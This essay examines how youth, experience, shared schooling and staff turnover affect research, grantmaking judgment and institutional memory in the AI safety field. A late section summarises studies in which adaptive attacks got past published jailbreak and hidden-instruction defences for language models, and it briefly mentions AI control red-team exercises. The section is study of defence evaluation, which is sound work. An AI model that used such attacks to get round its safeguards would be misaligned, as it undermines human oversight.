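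Theorists tend to peak earlier, which favours the young in theoretical alignment work, but agent foundations is one of the oldest parts of the field, and newcomers have a literature going back to the early 2000s to learn. Researchers who experiment on language models have less earlier work to learn, but experimental work tends to peak later. The 4.4-year difference is also small. If recent theorists in physics were 4.4 years younger than the average laureate for work done after 1985, they would still have been about 46.

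Part of what people attribute to youth may come from being new to a subject, which is possible at any age. Most of these studies measure career age, the number of years since a scientist's first paper. A physicist who moves into AI safety at 45 has a high career age but no old alignment theories to defend. Cui and colleagues found that people who change topic cite newer work, and the newcomers who revived subfields in Azoulay and colleagues' study came from outside them.

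Research on companies has found something similar. Azoulay, Jones, Kim and Miranda, in *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2020), used American administrative records and found that the founders of the fastest-growing 0.1% of start-ups were 45 on average when they started them. The result was similar in high technology, and founders with experience in the same industry were much more likely to succeed. This is some reason to be careful about young founders of AI safety organisations, though a company's growth is a poor measure of research, and the AI safety field is too new for anyone to have had 20 years' experience in it. Founders and managers also need to judge people and plans well, which is separate from being able to make discoveries.

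### What this predicts for alignment research

People under 30 will probably produce a large share of the important alignment work for as long as they make up a large share of the field. They should have an advantage in learning new methods quickly, and perhaps a small one in new areas of theory. The age at which people do their best work should rise as the literature grows, unless some discovery makes most of it obsolete. Career changers should do better than their lack of alignment experience suggests.

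Someone could test these predictions with a list of influential alignment papers and a random sample of others from the same years. They would need each author's age, years since first publication and years in AI safety. If authors new to AI safety were overrepresented among the influential papers whatever their age, the field would have good reason to recruit more experienced outsiders. If only authors under 30 were overrepresented, Hardy would look right. Citations would be a weak measure of influence here because a small group of researchers can easily cite each other, so it would be better to also ask people outside the group to judge the papers.

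The clearest arguments for young scientists that draw on this research are about science as a whole. Packalen and Bhattacharya think their results strengthen the case for funding young scientists, but warn against "unconditional idolatry of youth over experience". Wu wants countries to welcome young foreign researchers. Larrègue and Gingras quote The Economist's conclusion that in a technological race "it is helpful to have youth on your side". Within AI safety, the founders of the Atlas Fellowship argued for recruiting teenagers, but did not base their argument on this research.

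Even if the scientists' arguments are right, they don't apply well to AI safety. Wu and Evans worry about American science because its workforce is old, and they want a better balance between continuity and renewal. Most people in AI safety are under 30, so the field would get closer to that balance by hiring more 50-year-olds.

Mixed-age teams may be better than all-young or all-senior ones. In Packalen and Bhattacharya's data, the papers most likely to try new ideas had a young first author, who usually does most of the work, and a more experienced last author, who usually supervises it. The *Science* team also recommends collaboration between generations, but without too much hierarchy, because it found that senior scientists and reviewers push younger colleagues towards older references.

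A MATS fellow and mentor look like such a team, as do a doctoral student and a professor. But the experienced authors in the biomedical data were typically in mid-career, whereas an AI safety mentor may have only a few years more experience than the fellow. MATS could find out whether this matters by recording when its mentors published their first papers and comparing the work from their streams. It would have to allow for the possibility that more experienced mentors attract stronger fellows.

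## What youth and similar schooling do to judgment

People in AI safety decide which projects to fund, whom to hire and which laws to propose, and they often can't check afterwards whether they were right. A field full of young people with similar educations could get these decisions wrong for three reasons. Young people may have worse judgment than older people with the same experience. People who are new to a job may judge badly at any age. And people who learned the same things in the same places may all make the same mistake, even if each of them has good judgment.

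The right remedy depends on which of these is true. Hiring a 50-year-old would help with the first problem but might do nothing for the third, if that person had the same education and friends as everyone else.

### Does judgment improve with age?

The best-known evidence that judgment improves with age comes from *Reasoning about social conflicts improves into old age* (2010), by Igor Grossmann and colleagues. They asked people to read stories about conflicts between groups or individuals and predict what would happen next. HealthDay (2010) reported that people aged 60 and over saw more points of view, looked harder for compromises and more readily admitted what they did not know. They did this even though fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, declines with age. Grossmann and colleagues suggested giving older people key roles in legal decisions, counselling and negotiations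 between groups.

The study looks relevant because AI policy involves a lot of negotiation between groups that distrust each other. But it scored how people reasoned, not whether their predictions would have come true. Its youngest group was aged 25 to 40, so it can't show whether a 39-year-old reasons better than a 26-year-old.

The result also depends on where people live and how researchers measure wisdom. *Aging and Wisdom*, which used similar stories, found that wisdom rose with age among Americans from the Midwest but not among Japanese people from the Tokyo area. *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2023) combined 98 samples and found a correlation of only 0.04 between age and wisdom. If both followed bell curves, the older of two randomly chosen people would be wiser about 51% of the time. Grossmann's measure was the exception, with a small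 positive correlation.

A correlation near zero could hide a peak in middle age, because it measures only a steady rise or fall. Scores on three common measures are highest between about 40 and 60, according to *Finding the Balance to Quiet the Striving*, a review of research on ageing. If that pattern applies to decisions about AI, a field with few people over 40 is missing some of the best judges. But most of these measures ask about personal dilemmas or ask people to rate themselves, so they are weak evidence about who would choose good research grants.

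Personality predicts wisdom better than age does. Openness to new ideas and experiences had a correlation of 0.29 with wisdom, so the more open of two people would be the wiser one about 59% of the time. Dong and colleagues write in a plain-language summary of their work that wisdom requires only average intelligence, and that more intelligence than that makes no difference.

A privileged background doesn't seem to help either. *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts* (Brienza and Grossmann, 2017) found, in an online survey of 2,145 people and a laboratory study of 299, that people of higher social class reasoned less wisely about conflicts with others. The difference was specific to conflicts between people, so it could matter for managing staff or negotiating with officials but may not affect technical decisions.

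### When experience teaches

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in expert judgment, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions were often right. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, but they mostly agreed. The article concludes that people can develop trustworthy intuition only if their environment is regular enough to contain reliable clues about what will happen, and they have the chance to learn those clues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

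Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and found a set of warning signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. An experienced stock picker has as much practice, but public information contains hardly any clues to how a share price will change.

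Long-term political forecasting fails the test too. Kahneman and Klein think the task itself is impossible, because history depends on too many accidents. They cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, who forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who seemed to have a talent for predicting which patients would get typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

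Even real experts are usually skilled at only some parts of their job. An auditor may be good at checking accounts but bad at spotting fraud, and neither the auditor nor the client can easily tell where the skill ends. Confidence is a poor guide to how good someone's judgment is. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, and he stayed sure even after the training school's results showed that his assessments were nearly worthless.

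Whether a 45-year-old judges better than a 25-year-old depends on what the older person has spent 20 years doing and whether they found out when they were wrong. In AI safety, an engineer who runs experiments every day quickly learns whether the code works, while someone who has spent ten years predicting how superhuman AI will behave has had practice but almost no feedback.

### What predicts good forecasts

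Forecasting tournaments test judgment more directly than wisdom questionnaires because forecasts can be checked against what happens. The best-known entrant was the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a series of tournaments for American intelligence agencies. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* ranks the factors associated with accuracy, based on both their importance and confidence in the evidence. Past performance in the same broad area comes first and practice comes last. Intelligence and then knowledge of the subject are in the middle, below deliberation time and teamwork. Age is not on the list, but it may not have been tested.

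This partly supports recruiters who look for very able people, since intelligence did help. It gives less support to hiring people only for their long experience. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) describes the best forecasters as partly discovered and partly created. Ability mattered, but so did motivation, task-specific skills and a good work environment.

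The questions covered events from a few weeks to several months away, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), so forecasters could learn from their mistakes. People who do well on such questions may have no special skill at predicting the effects of a law over ten years.

### Who decides where the money goes

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, that 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers and together direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The amounts are growing quickly. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving manager posting as lukeprog wrote in May 2026 that the organisation expected to give about $1 billion to AI projects that year from its main donor alone. Divided among 30 to 60 people, that would be $17 million to $33 million each,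 not counting money from other funders.

Some of these people started young. Hazell joined Coefficient Giving straight after graduate school. According to lukeprog, generalist grantmaking jobs there often suit people who have just finished a first degree, and four members of the team were hired during or soon after their studies. Jenna Parr commented in reply that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. However, specialist and management jobs require experience, and the shortage of managers limits how many beginners the team can take.

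80,000 Hours, by contrast, describes grantmaking as something people often do after becoming experienced in a field. Both could be right, because grantmaking involves several tasks with different kinds of feedback. A grantmaker can find out within a year whether a new organisation has hired good staff and published anything, but nobody can yet observe whether the grant made a catastrophe less likely. So someone could become very good at picking competent founders and still have no skill at picking the projects that matter most.

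Coefficient Giving says it has learned from more than a decade of watching what its grants achieved. Some of that feedback may be misleading in the same way as the typhoid doctor's. Suppose a grantmaker funds one of two equally good proposals. The funded group hires people and becomes well known, while the other gives up. The grantmaker then seems to have judged well, even though the grant caused the difference. To check, a funder could track rejected applicants who found money elsewhere, or choose at random among borderline proposals.

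Experience may not matter much for ordinary grants. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has done grantmaking, pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund temporarily hires people who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of study. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop. The reply was that much of Coefficient Giving's work now consists of planning new organisations and finding people to found them, which takes more time and knowledge. Neither side compared results.

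A funder could also score its staff's predictions the way forecasting tournaments do. If a grantmaker gives a project an 80% chance of reaching its goal within a year, the error score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it succeeds and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails. After a hundred grants, the averages would show fairly well who was good at predicting which projects would succeed. Coefficient Giving attached forecasts to many of its grants when it was called Open Philanthropy, so it may already have the data to check whether experienced grantmakers predict better.

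### Is advocacy experience worth having?

Critics have questioned whether the people who fund AI policy work know enough about politics, since few of them have done advocacy. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* put this criticism to a grantmaker, who gave three replies. Senior people who move into grantmaking leave work that may be more valuable. Experienced hires from outside the field do not always work out, so it is usually better to hire someone young who shares the goal and give them time to learn. And people learn less from advocacy than is often thought, because its effects are slow and hard to see, and advocates often strongly disagree about which of their actions helped.

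The last reply fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions well, at least on whether a policy reduces the risk from AI. But advocates get quick feedback on other questions, such as whether a legislator's office will take a second meeting, whether a committee keeps the wording they proposed, and which official can block a plan. Someone who has done this for ten years should be better at telling which lobbying plans are realistic.

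The reply also counts against grantmakers. If advocates can't learn which campaigns work, a funder one step further away can't either, and should be cautious about choosing between campaigns. The claim that young recruits need time to learn is also slightly at odds with the claim that experience teaches little, although a recruit could learn about grantmaking without learning about politics. The person who gave these replies had started in grantmaking early in their own career, which is a reason to look for a second opinion but doesn't make the arguments wrong.

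Employers interviewed by MATS Research said that many technically strong candidates for policy jobs did not know basics such as which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how governments make rules. A candidate can learn some of this from a textbook in a week. Employers thought much of the rest, such as political timing and how to build relationships across party lines, takes direct experience. They suggested placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks instead of giving them policy projects to do alone. The suggestion is sensible and would work for both a 24-year-old and a 50-year-old engineer.

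There is therefore more reason to worry about inexperience at particular tasks than about youth. A funder could fill much of the gap in political experience by funding a few experienced advocates, if their advice can change decisions.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Twenty people who pool their opinions usually judge better than one, because their mistakes partly cancel out. This works much less well if they tend to make the same mistakes.

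Suppose that *n* people each estimate something, that each person's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

(σ² / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

If *m* people made completely independent errors, the variance would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

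For 20 people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 20 / 6.7, or about three. The table gives it for other cases.

| People | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

Averaging people's judgments removes the errors unique to each person but leaves the errors they share. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the average of even a million people would be only as accurate as the average of 3.3 independent judges.

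An outsider can therefore improve a group's judgment a lot. A 21st member like the other 20 would raise the effective number by about 0.015. Someone equally accurate whose errors were independent would raise it by 1, and someone whose independent errors had twice the variance would raise it by 0.5. To get the full gain from the equally accurate outsider, the group would have to give that person about a quarter of the total weight. With one vote in 21, the same person would add only about 0.3.

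Kahneman and Klein give an example of how able people can share an error. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. About half of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got this wrong, compared with 90% at some less selective universities. A committee of elite students could still easily settle on 10 cents, because that answer is so tempting.

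Several features of AI safety could raise ρ. Many newcomers take similar introductory courses, and the same few fellowships train many of those who stay. Employers rely on recommendations from people they know, who may favour candidates who think as they do. Grantmakers also advise the organisations they fund on strategy, so one person's mistake can spread to several projects. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that Coefficient Giving provides well over half of the field's philanthropic money, which makes a shared mistake there especially harmful.

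Nobody has measured ρ for AI safety researchers or grantmakers. People in the field disagree strongly about which research will work, so they probably don't all think alike. But all sides could still share an assumption, such as how soon very powerful AI will arrive or whether companies will cooperate with regulators. To measure ρ, someone could ask AI safety researchers, other machine-learning researchers and policy officials the same hundred questions about the coming year, then compare how often people within each group were wrong in the same direction. This would show whether the field is unusually uniform on short-term questions, but the result might not hold for long-term ones.

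Hiring people of different ages would be a crude way to add variety. A 60-year-old who taught half the staff could share more of their errors than a 25-year-old who studied law in Nairobi. The field lacks lawyers and social scientists, who could help because their different training may lead them to make different errors.

Similar people have the advantage of understanding and trusting each other quickly, and the tournament results suggest that teamwork improves forecasts. Members of a group can keep some independence by writing down their estimates before they talk. Kahneman and Klein also recommend Klein's "premortem", in which team members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and take two minutes to write down why. This makes it easier to voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves, but it can't bring out an objection that nobody in the room has thought of.

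### Fewer commitments to defend

A 25-year-old who has spent six months on a research method can drop it more easily than a professor whose laboratory and reputation depend on it. This is an advantage for a young field like AI safety because AI changes quickly, and it fits the evidence that younger scientists take up new ideas sooner.

Young people have other constraints, though. A fellow may need a reference from a mentor and money from one large funder, and may have no other career to return to. A lawyer who joined at 45 can say the field is working on the wrong problem and go back to practising law.

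Being ready to change course also helps only if good evidence prompts the change. In the forecasting tournaments, people who made more predictions on the same question tended to be more accurate, but news arrived every week and each question was soon answered. Someone who keeps revising an estimate of when AI will surpass humans may instead be following their friends' mood.

### Apollo mission control

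When Apollo 11 returned from the Moon in July 1969, the average age in NASA's mission control was about 28. Steve Bales, the guidance officer for the landing, was 26, and Jack Garman, who advised him on the computer, was 24. People sometimes cite this team as proof that young people can handle great responsibility.

Their supervisors were older. Gene Kranz, the flight director for the landing, was 35. His superior Chris Kraft, the director of flight operations, was 45 and had worked in aeronautical research and flight testing since 1945. Robert Gilruth, who ran the centre in Houston, was 55.

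The controllers also got a lot of practice with fast feedback. Shortly before the launch, instructors simulated a landing in which the computer raised an unfamiliar alarm. Bales aborted, and the instructors told the team afterwards that the landing could safely have continued. Kranz had the team work out which alarms required an abort, and Garman kept a handwritten list. When a similar alarm sounded during the real landing, Garman recognised it, Bales said to go on, and the astronauts landed.

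Experienced supervisors did not protect NASA from shared mistakes. In January 1967, three astronauts died when fire broke out in their capsule during a ground test. The cabin was full of pure oxygen under pressure, but NASA and its contractor had not classed the test as hazardous because the rocket had no fuel in it. Many experienced engineers had accepted the assumption that a test without fuel was not hazardous.

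The team had not come from elite universities either. Bales had studied at Iowa State, Kraft at Virginia Tech and Kranz at a college of Saint Louis University. But most of the team were engineers, so they may still have shared blind spots.

AI safety also has young staff, but it has far fewer people like Kraft and Gilruth, and much of its work can't be rehearsed. Mission control could simulate a landing because physicists knew how a spacecraft would move, but nobody can yet reliably simulate how a government or a superhuman AI would act. Some technical work is easier to rehearse. When AI control researchers have one team attack a set of safeguards and another defend them, both teams soon find out whether the safeguards held. Young researchers could learn a lot from repeating such exercises, especially if someone more experienced chose the attacks.

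## How the field keeps or loses what it has learned

Jack Garman's handwritten list of computer alarms is a small example of institutional memory, the knowledge of past work, decisions and mistakes that an organisation or field keeps when people leave. If Garman had quit a week before the Moon landing, NASA would still have had his list, its simulators, and its routine of rehearsing failures and studying them afterwards. But it would have lost someone who knew the alarms well enough to recognise one under pressure.

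AI safety researchers keep what they know partly in their heads and partly in papers, forum posts, working habits and shared code. A resignation directly removes only what is in the researcher's head, so the damage depends on how much of that knowledge exists nowhere else.

### What is hard to write down

Tacit knowledge is knowledge people can't fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used historical records and designers' recollections to study how much building a nuclear weapon depends on it. They concluded that if design work stopped and nobody trained a new generation, anyone who wanted the bomb again would have to partly reinvent it.

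In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that about six people could perhaps solve the theoretical problems of designing an atomic bomb. By April 1943 the basic idea was clear enough to teach new recruits in five lectures. Yet the technical staff at Los Alamos grew to about 3,000, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. They had to learn how to shape plutonium, mould explosives without cracks or bubbles, and set off a whole shell of explosive almost simultaneously.

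In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American atomic bomb. Soviet scientists still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it, as Mackenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*. This was partly because they had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb, apparently because a few experienced people could not replace an organisation of thousands.

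Computers did not remove the need for experience either. By the late 1980s, nuclear weapons designers had programs of up to a million lines, but they told MacKenzie and Spinardi that these explained 95% of the physics at best. They considered a prediction good if it came within 25% of the measured yield. Their jobs gave them some reason to stress how irreplaceable they were, but the slow pace of Soviet and British copying also suggests that experience was needed.

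Most AI safety experiments should be easier to pass on, because a stranger can rerun the same code on the same model. It is harder to teach someone in writing how to judge whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug, whom to hire, or which projects to support. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that field-builders need tacit knowledge that they can't bring from another field or pick up in a reading group. Its author had organised effective altruism groups, but credits six months of full-time work with a mentor for making the move into AI safety possible.

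### What turnover does to an organisation

*Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (Ton and Huckman, 2008) analysed 48 months of data from the American stores of a large retail chain. Higher staff turnover was associated with lower profit margins and worse customer service. The association was weaker where managers kept closely to the company's standard procedures, presumably because newcomers could follow them without knowing what their predecessors knew.

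A bad manager could drive away both staff and customers, so turnover may not have caused all of the difference. Other results are mixed. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019) found that in 30 divisions of one agency, a little turnover was associated with better performance on highly standardised tasks, and a lot with worse performance. *When Does Employee Turnover Matter?* argues that the overall rate matters less than who leaves, who replaces them and whether the departures come close together.

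Research has fewer standard procedures than a shop, so they probably protect AI safety organisations less when people leave. But researchers also need new ideas, while a shop mostly needs to keep doing what works. Outsiders revived some areas of biomedicine after an eminent scientist died, so a departure can help a field even if it hurts the team.

### Fellowships and short grants

A fellow who leaves a project after 12 weeks takes along much of what they learned. If they stay in AI safety, the field keeps that knowledge but the project may not. Most MATS alumni do stay, so most of their experience probably remains in the field.

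Publication preserves some of the rest. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 56 of the 73 respondents from cohorts 4 to 7 (about 77%) had published something since the programme. The true share without a publication may be higher than the remaining quarter, because successful alumni were more likely to answer, or lower, because MATS counted missing answers as "no". A paper usually describes the version of an experiment that worked, so even a fellow who publishes may leave no record of the first eight weeks.

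What people learn on individual grants is more easily lost than what fellows learn. A fellow's mentor usually remembers the project, but an independent researcher may have no colleagues who know what they tried. If their grant ends and they take a job elsewhere, they may never share their notes.

### Turnover at a funder

The people who give out such grants change often too. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal (2023) describes three years at a fund that supports individuals and small projects, many of them in AI safety. Fund managers worked part-time, generally 3 to 10 hours a week. During this period, two established managers left, and three others and several temporary managers joined and left. Most wanted to concentrate on their main jobs.

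Meanwhile, applications to the fund rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023. Bergal, who chaired the fund, found that the time she spent on each application was roughly inversely proportional to how long its main evaluator had been there. If the proportion were exact, an application would take her four times as long when its evaluator had been there for three months as when they had been there for a year. If applications were split evenly between evaluators with three months' and a year's experience, she would spend 2.5 times as long overall as if every evaluator had been there for a year.

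Bergal had only recently begun to write down policies for new managers. Managers also discussed grants with each other less, which removed another way for newcomers to learn. The fund had stopped requiring detailed public reports on its grants because it was overwhelmed with applications. It instead published a database that shows what it supported but gives outsiders less of the reasoning. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 11% of the money it recommended went to grants it did not report publicly.

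Turnover was only part of the problem. The collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange brought more applications and made each decision harder, and part-time staff would have struggled with four times the workload even if nobody had left. Bergal saw no particular reason to think the quality of grants had fallen. But Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, commented that managers got little training or guidance and, being busy, relied heavily on their personal networks. When a fund hasn't written down what makes a good applicant, new managers tend to favor people they or their friends already know.

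### The end of the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford lost its staff over several years before it closed. It had about 40 at its peak, shortly before the pandemic. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) reports that the university's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring or raising money from 2020. Leading researchers left, and so did most of a promising group of junior researchers. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg worked there for most of its existence, and his report gives little of the faculty's side.

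The institute's largest team, which studied AI governance, had already left the university in 2021 and become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Leaving as a whole team was a good way to preserve institutional memory, because its members could keep their shared habits and projects. Other researchers spread out across universities, nonprofits, AI companies and government.

The Future of Humanity Institute also left good written records. Its closing page links to its technical reports, main books and papers, and old versions of its website. Sandberg's report includes a chapter on what went wrong and one for anyone starting a similar institute. Lunch conversations and seminars are harder to archive, as are the whiteboards in one seminar room, which Sandberg calls the institute's "shared brains". A reader can learn what the researchers concluded, but not much about how they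 chose promising questions before anyone else took them seriously.

### Reorganisations at OpenAI

OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike went to Anthropic and Sutskever founded a company, Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI moved the work into its other research groups and put co-founder John Schulman in charge of research on the risks of more powerful models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI reportedly dissolves its existential AI risk team* (2024).

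Schulman left for Anthropic three months later and moved again in February 2025 to Thinking Machines, a start-up, according to a post on the EA Forum. Any continuity he provided was therefore spread across three companies in less than a year.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated that the number of people working there on the safety of very advanced AI fell from about 30 to 16 during 2024. He told Goldman (2024) that some who stayed had joined other teams where they could do similar work. The estimate is one critic's, but Goldman's article, *Exodus at OpenAI*, names ten people who left, including Sutskever and Leike.

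OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times since.

| Team | When it ended | Where the people or work went |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Other research groups; many staff left |
| AGI readiness | October 2024 | Other teams; its leader left |
| Mission alignment | Early 2026 | Seven staff moved to other teams |
| Preparedness | July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this | Senior staff in existing teams, by subject |

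Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's leader became OpenAI's "chief futurist". The leader had left by August. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI told TNW that the team still exists and that its research leaders report to the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

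Nobody appears to have lost a job in the Preparedness change, so OpenAI should still have most of the team's tacit knowledge. Biosecurity experts may even learn more by working next to the engineers who build the models. The risk is that routines get lost. If one team used to compare all the dangers of a new model before release, someone else has to take that over and needs to know why the team made its earlier decisions.

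When researchers move between companies, the field can keep their skills. But they can't freely share confidential results, and a company may restrict what they publish. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on research about risks at OpenAI. Findings that only one company's staff can read are of little use to nonprofits or government institutes, and rivals may have to rediscover them.

### Repeated mistakes

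For years, researchers have made the mistake of testing their defences for AI models against attacks that weren't designed well enough to exploit each defence's weaknesses. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke 13 published defences against inputs subtly altered to fool a model, all of which had been tested in this inadequate way.

Five years later, Milad Nasr and colleagues found the same problem with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), they got past 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and malicious hidden instructions, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Tramèr and Nicholas Carlini worked on both studies.

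The lesson was in print, and the people who had taught it were still in the field, so the field had not simply forgotten it. Devising a strong attack may be a skill that people don't learn by reading advice. Researchers also have little incentive to break a defence they hope to publish. Routinely having someone else attack every defence before publication might fix both problems, but better archives would not.

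A second case concerns work outside the field. Stephen Casper argued in a 2023 Alignment Forum series that interpretability researchers in AI safety had reinvented or renamed several existing ideas. One example was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. It overlaps with older machine-learning research on "disentangled" representations. Anthropic's main paper on superposition discussed that research, but a newcomer who searches only for "superposition" will miss papers that use only the older term.

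Neither case shows that turnover caused researchers to repeat earlier work. Someone could test this by counting how many later fellows, without knowing it, repeated projects that fellows abandoned in 2023.

### Does informal publishing help?

AI safety researchers quickly put a lot of their thinking online, including arguments that a journal would reject as unfinished. The Future of Humanity Institute helped start the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006, LessWrong grew out of it, and the old posts and the disagreements in their comments are still available. A 22-year-old can follow an argument from before they started school. Comments also preserve corrections, such as those identifying gaps and double counting in the 2025 headcount of the field. The field's written record of its ideas and debates is probably better than the age of its workforce would suggest.

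Forum posts are often hard to find. Many have informal titles, no abstract and a pseudonymous author, and academics outside the field may never look at the forums. AI search tools can help when two people use different words for the same idea, but only if someone has written the idea down.

Failed projects are the largest gap in the public record. If an idea doesn't work, each person who tries it has a probability *w* of publishing the failure, and nobody hears about it any other way, then on average 1/*w* people will try it before the failure is published. At 10%, ten fellows would each spend 12 weeks on the idea, and nine of them would be repeating the first one's work. At 50%, two fellows would try it. Even after the failure is published, people who don't find the post will keep trying the idea.

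Informal publishing could raise *w*, because a post about a failure takes less work than a paper and doesn't have to satisfy a reviewer who wants positive results. In March 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in a post that sparse autoencoders had done worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. But a secure team at a large company risks less by publishing a disappointing result than a fellow who needs a job does. Bergal and Sandberg wrote their frankest accounts when they were leaving or had nothing left to protect.

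Reviews make scattered work easier to find. A forum user called Larks published an annual review of AI safety research from 2016 to 2021, and Gavin Leech and colleagues began a new series in late 2023. The first series depended on one volunteer, which led to a gap of nearly two years just as the large intake of newcomers began. *A genealogy of AI safety* now covers the longer history. Textbooks such as Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) save newcomers from piecing together the basics, but they go out of date quickly and are a poor source for last year's failed experiments.

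Long-serving staff can fill some of these gaps. A research manager who has seen 50 projects can warn a fellow that somebody tried the same thing two years ago, and explain what has changed since. But research managers are scarce and they leave too, so someone also needs to write down what they know. MATS already asks most fellows for a research plan halfway through. It could also ask for a page at the end on what did not work, and have research managers search those pages before the next cohort begins.
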